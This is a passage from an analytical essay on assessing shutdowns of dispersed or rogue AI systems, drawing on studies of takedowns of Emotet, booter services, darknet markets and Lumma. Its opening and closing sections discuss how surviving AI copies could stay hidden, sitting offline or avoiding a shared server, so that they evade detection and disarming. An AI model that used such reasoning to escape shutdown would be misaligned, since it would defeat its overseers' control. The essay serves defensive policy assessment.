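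A surviving copy of a model is much harder to rule out. Air and colleagues list signs that a self-replicating AI would produce: large file transfers, unusual use of chips, newly started software for running models, and scans of the network for new targets. A copy that nobody is running produces none of these signs. Ordinary AI companies also move large models and start new servers all the time, so the assessor would have to pick out the suspicious cases.

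In the example with 20 sites, the chance that the authority eliminated every copy was 36 per cent. Suppose a year passes without any sign of the model. If any survivors would have had an 80 per cent chance of revealing themselves in that time, the probability that none exists rises to

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.2) = 0.74

But if the only surviving copy would be a file on a disconnected drive, a quiet year is equally likely whether or not that file exists, so the probability stays at 36 per cent. An assessor can't treat a quiet year as evidence without some idea of what a surviving copy would be doing.

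When the authority detects no activity, it may still not know how many copies remain, who has them, or whether somebody is retraining one on a machine with no network connection. A criminal group might keep a copy for years until it had a use for the model or better hardware, and the authority's records would show a complete success the whole time.

The assessor can learn more by finding out what hardware a surviving copy would need to run. If the model requires dozens of advanced chips, she can monitor the places that have them, and a copy elsewhere poses little immediate danger. If it runs on one ordinary chip, there are too many places to watch. She should then report how many known copies the authority has accounted for and state that others may exist.

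## What takedowns of criminal computer networks show

No known study has measured what happens after an authority shuts down a dispersed AI system, but police have been closing criminal computer networks for years, and researchers have measured some of the results. The targets include botnets (networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely), websites that sell attacks on other people's internet connections, and darknet markets (hidden sites that sell drugs and stolen data). These networks span many countries, and their operators can start again elsewhere. The networks also cause harm every day, so investigators can measure that harm before and after a takedown.

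### Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole banking details. Its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, some of whom installed ransomware. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet had apparently infected about 1.6 million computers over the previous nine months.

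The police could reach the infected computers without finding each one, because Emotet regularly downloaded updates from its operators' servers. The police put their own file on those servers, and computers that downloaded it stopped communicating with the operators. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the police also set Emotet to uninstall itself on a chosen date, and that Ukraine arrested two people who ran its network.

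Other malware distributors temporarily replaced Emotet. In November 2021, about ten months after the takedown, a separate botnet called TrickBot began installing Emotet on computers again. CyberScoop's *Emotet’s comeback is getting a boost from fellow botnet TrickBot* reports that the security company Check Point counted 113 organisations that Emotet targeted in the first week of December, about half the weekly figure of 219 from shortly before the takedown.

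Emotet's ten months of inactivity probably resulted mostly from the takedown, though it had also gone quiet in the summer of 2019 without any police action. Harm to victims fell by less than Emotet's activity did, because criminals could buy access to infected computers from its competitors. Check Point's count covers only Emotet, so it doesn't measure the size of that difference.

A later change by Microsoft may have done more lasting damage to Emotet. The botnet spread mainly through macros, small programs inside Office documents, and in July 2022 Microsoft disabled macros in documents from the internet. This affected every copy of Emotet that relied on macros, wherever its servers were. The security company ESET's site, WeLiveSecurity (2023), reported that infections then fell sharply. The operators tried other methods, and the botnet went quiet in April 2023, although ESET didn't know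 why.

### Attack-for-hire sites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell such attacks for perhaps $10 to $20 a month, often to young people who want to disconnect opponents from online games. Researchers can measure this trade unusually well because it produces tens of thousands of attacks a week that they can observe.

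*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, used data from a network of honeypots, decoy servers that attackers try to use to bounce traffic at their victims. It also used the running totals of attacks that booters publish to impress customers, which the researchers tested for signs of fakery. They modelled how many attacks the honeypots would be expected to record each week from June 2016 to April 2019, given the long-term trend and the time of year. Attacks fell well below the modelled number in five periods, each soon after a well-known event.

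| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30 per cent | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24 per cent | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter (April 2018) | 21 per cent | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other police actions (October 2018) | 40 per cent | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
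| FBI seizes 15 booter domains (December 2018) | 32 per cent | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column multiplies the fall by its duration. It measures an event's effect only if the event caused the fall, which is uncertain because the researchers identified the falls first and then matched them to events. Differences between countries are some evidence of a causal link. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but not significantly in Russia, where operators have less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

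The December 2018 operation included three arrests and took seven working booters offline, including two of the three largest. The remaining one of those three ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. Attacks didn't start growing again until March, when one of the closed sites returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues say that Kopp's team found a smaller effect, possibly because they modelled only four months and so couldn't allow for seasonal changes. APNIC's summary of Kopp's study, *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), describes a booter that had registered a spare domain in advance and whose new address was among the world's million most popular websites three days after the seizure.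 The FBI had seized the booters' websites, but the servers that amplified their attacks probably stayed online.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI tried again on a larger scale, seizing 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues worked with the police to redirect the seized domains to their own page, where they counted visitors (*Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025). Twenty-five of the booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. Their new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks.

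Vu and colleagues compared four sets of attack records. The table's last two columns show the coefficients of their statistical model as percentages. Christmas 2021 is a useful comparison because there was no takedown that winter.

| Source of the weekly count | Before | After | Modelled fall, December 2022 | Modelled fall, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge University's honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39 per cent | 37 per cent |
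| AmpPot, another set of honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43 per cent | None |
| Alerts from the security company Netscout, for the type of attack most common among booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13 per cent | 9 per cent, not statistically significant |

Netscout's data show a raw fall of 30 per cent, but the model attributes only about half of that to the takedown period. Two of the four sources also show a similar fall a year earlier, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues still think the operation had an effect, because 2022 was the only year in which all four sources fell significantly together. They treat six weeks as an upper limit on how long the effect lasted, since part of the drop may be the usual Christmas decline.

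In the later study, the number of attacks took about six weeks to recover after the 2018 operation, compared with at least ten in the earlier one. Four researchers worked on both studies, so the disagreement is a reason not to trust any exact duration. The researchers test several start and end dates and choose those that fit best, and when attacks recover gradually, the drop has no obvious end date.

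In a second wave on 5 May 2023, police seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already been seized in December. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. A quarter of the IP addresses that visited the seized sites had visited more than one of them, so many customers already knew of other booters. New, smaller booters accounted for most of the recovery after the first wave, and the two largest booters survived both waves.

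According to headlines collected by the security company Aviatrix, officials seized another 53 domains and European police emailed 75,000 people in April 2026 asking them to stop. No follow-up study of that operation seems to exist yet.

### Darknet markets and stolen passwords

In July 2017 police closed AlphaBay, then the largest darknet market. Many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, which the Dutch police had secretly taken over the month before. Europol, the EU's police agency, said that new registrations at Hansa rose eightfold. The Dutch police, who had expected AlphaBay's users to move there, recorded buyers' addresses and sellers' messages as evidence for about four weeks and then closed Hansa too.

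Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh later followed sellers from both sites to another market, Dream. Sellers from Hansa started again under new identities more often than sellers from AlphaBay did, which meant losing the customer ratings attached to their old names. The researchers concluded that the Hansa operation had disrupted sellers more than the closure of AlphaBay had. This is evidence about sellers' behaviour and doesn't show that people bought fewer drugs.

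Operation Onymous, in which police closed several darknet markets at once in 2014, had a clearer result. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, whose study Collier and colleagues summarise, found that the number of active dealers fell for about two months and that drug consumption fell by less. They found no long-term effect on the trade.

The pattern was similar for Lumma, malware that steals passwords. In May 2025 Microsoft and several governments seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains, after Microsoft had counted some 394,000 infected computers in two months. The security company Trend Micro reported that Lumma was targeting its usual number of accounts again by July. Activity fell again in September, after someone published personal details of people said to run Lumma, and Lumma's customers began moving to competing malware. Trend Micro's figures come from its own customers and aren't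 compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, but they suggest that exposing the operators hurt Lumma at least as much as losing its domains did.

### What makes an effect last

Closing many services at once seems to work better than closing one. After police seized Webstresser, the largest booter, attacks stayed down for three weeks. They stayed down for ten weeks or more after each of the two broadest actions. One of those was the closure of the HackForums section where customers compared booters and found new ones. That closure made every booter harder to find, and attacks stayed down longer than after any seizure in the study.

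The evidence on arrests is weaker. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to have its full effect, though an arrest should stop the same person from opening a new site the next day. They found no consistent benefit from publicity about sentences, and they cite Isak Ladegaard's finding that revenue on darknet drug markets appeared to rise after well-publicised sentences. Emotet returned despite two arrests, with help from another criminal group.

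Users' trust clearly matters to individual sites, since the booters that returned in 2022 lost most of their visitors. It seems to matter less to the market as a whole, because attacks recovered anyway. Britain's National Crime Agency had some success discouraging new customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

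Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the advertising campaign, while those on American targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues put both countries on the same scale and measured the slope of each trend. The British slope fell from 3.2 to −0.1 (a change of −3.3), while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8 (+1.5). If the British slope would otherwise have changed as the American one did, the adverts lowered it by 4.8. The comparison with another country makes this some of the best evidence in the field, though it depends on the two countries being alike. Growth resumed within months of the campaign's end, and similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

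It is uncertain whether repeated action helps. The second wave in 2023 had almost no measurable effect, perhaps because the first had already driven out the less committed operators. But Vu and colleagues found that people on HackForums had become more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and that few still claimed booters were legal. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the aim as making sure that "the market never feels stable again". This aim is reasonable for a crime that mostly attracts teenagers, but it is too vague to test.

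### How far the comparison holds for AI

A booter's owner can replace a seized domain in about an hour for a few dollars. A large cluster of advanced chips is much harder to replace or hide, so seizing the hardware for a very large training run should have a much longer effect. An order that takes a chatbot's website offline but leaves its weights and chips untouched is more like a booter seizure.

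Copies of an AI model are harder to disable than botnets. Computers infected with Emotet received commands from central servers, so whoever controlled the servers could disarm them all. Another botnet, Conficker, still infected millions of machines years after defenders had cut off its operators, but the operators could no longer use them. A forgotten copy of an AI model, however, would still work for anyone with suitable chips. Police could disarm a rogue AI the way they disarmed Emotet only if its copies relied on a common server, and a capable system would have good reason to avoid relying on one.

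Criminals who sold access to a stolen model would be more like booter operators. They would need a website, a way to take payments and a reputation, and police could attack all three. The booter studies suggest that such a service would probably return within days of a takedown, but with far fewer customers, and that some of those it lost would have moved to competitors.

Unlike all these criminals, state-backed developers have a government that won't arrest them or hand them over. It can also pay for new equipment, whereas most booters earn very little. Warnings that scare teenagers away from crime won't deter a defence ministry. Police can seize websites every few months at little risk, but each act of sabotage against a foreign state could start a war.

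A temporary effect is also less useful against some AI dangers. A takedown that cuts attacks by a third for ten weeks spares some victims, even if attacks then return to their old level. But a ten-week delay to a training run that would end in disaster only postpones the disaster, unless someone uses the time to make the model safer or stop the project for good.

### Which methods carry over

The booter researchers' statistical model would work for any AI harm that happens often enough to be counted weekly, such as fraud with cloned voices or sexualised images of real people. An assessor would need at least a year or two of weekly figures from before the action to separate its effect from existing trends and seasonal changes. A comparison country would also help, as it did in the study of Italy's ChatGPT block.

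An evaluator should also use several independent sources. If the booter researchers had relied only on Netscout's data, they would have seen a fall in attacks in December 2022 no larger than the one at the previous Christmas. Police could redirect visitors from a seized AI service to a page that counts them, as in the booter takedowns, and then track how much traffic its replacements receive. Honeypots, which are decoy servers that record an intruder's methods, might also detect AI systems that spread by breaking into servers, but they would miss a system that recognised the decoys.

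None of these methods would measure the effect of stopping a single training run, so an assessor would still have to estimate the delay it caused. But the takedown studies can help her decide when to check for a recovery. Some booters were back within hours, while Emotet took ten months to return, so she should check soon after the action and keep checking for at least a year.
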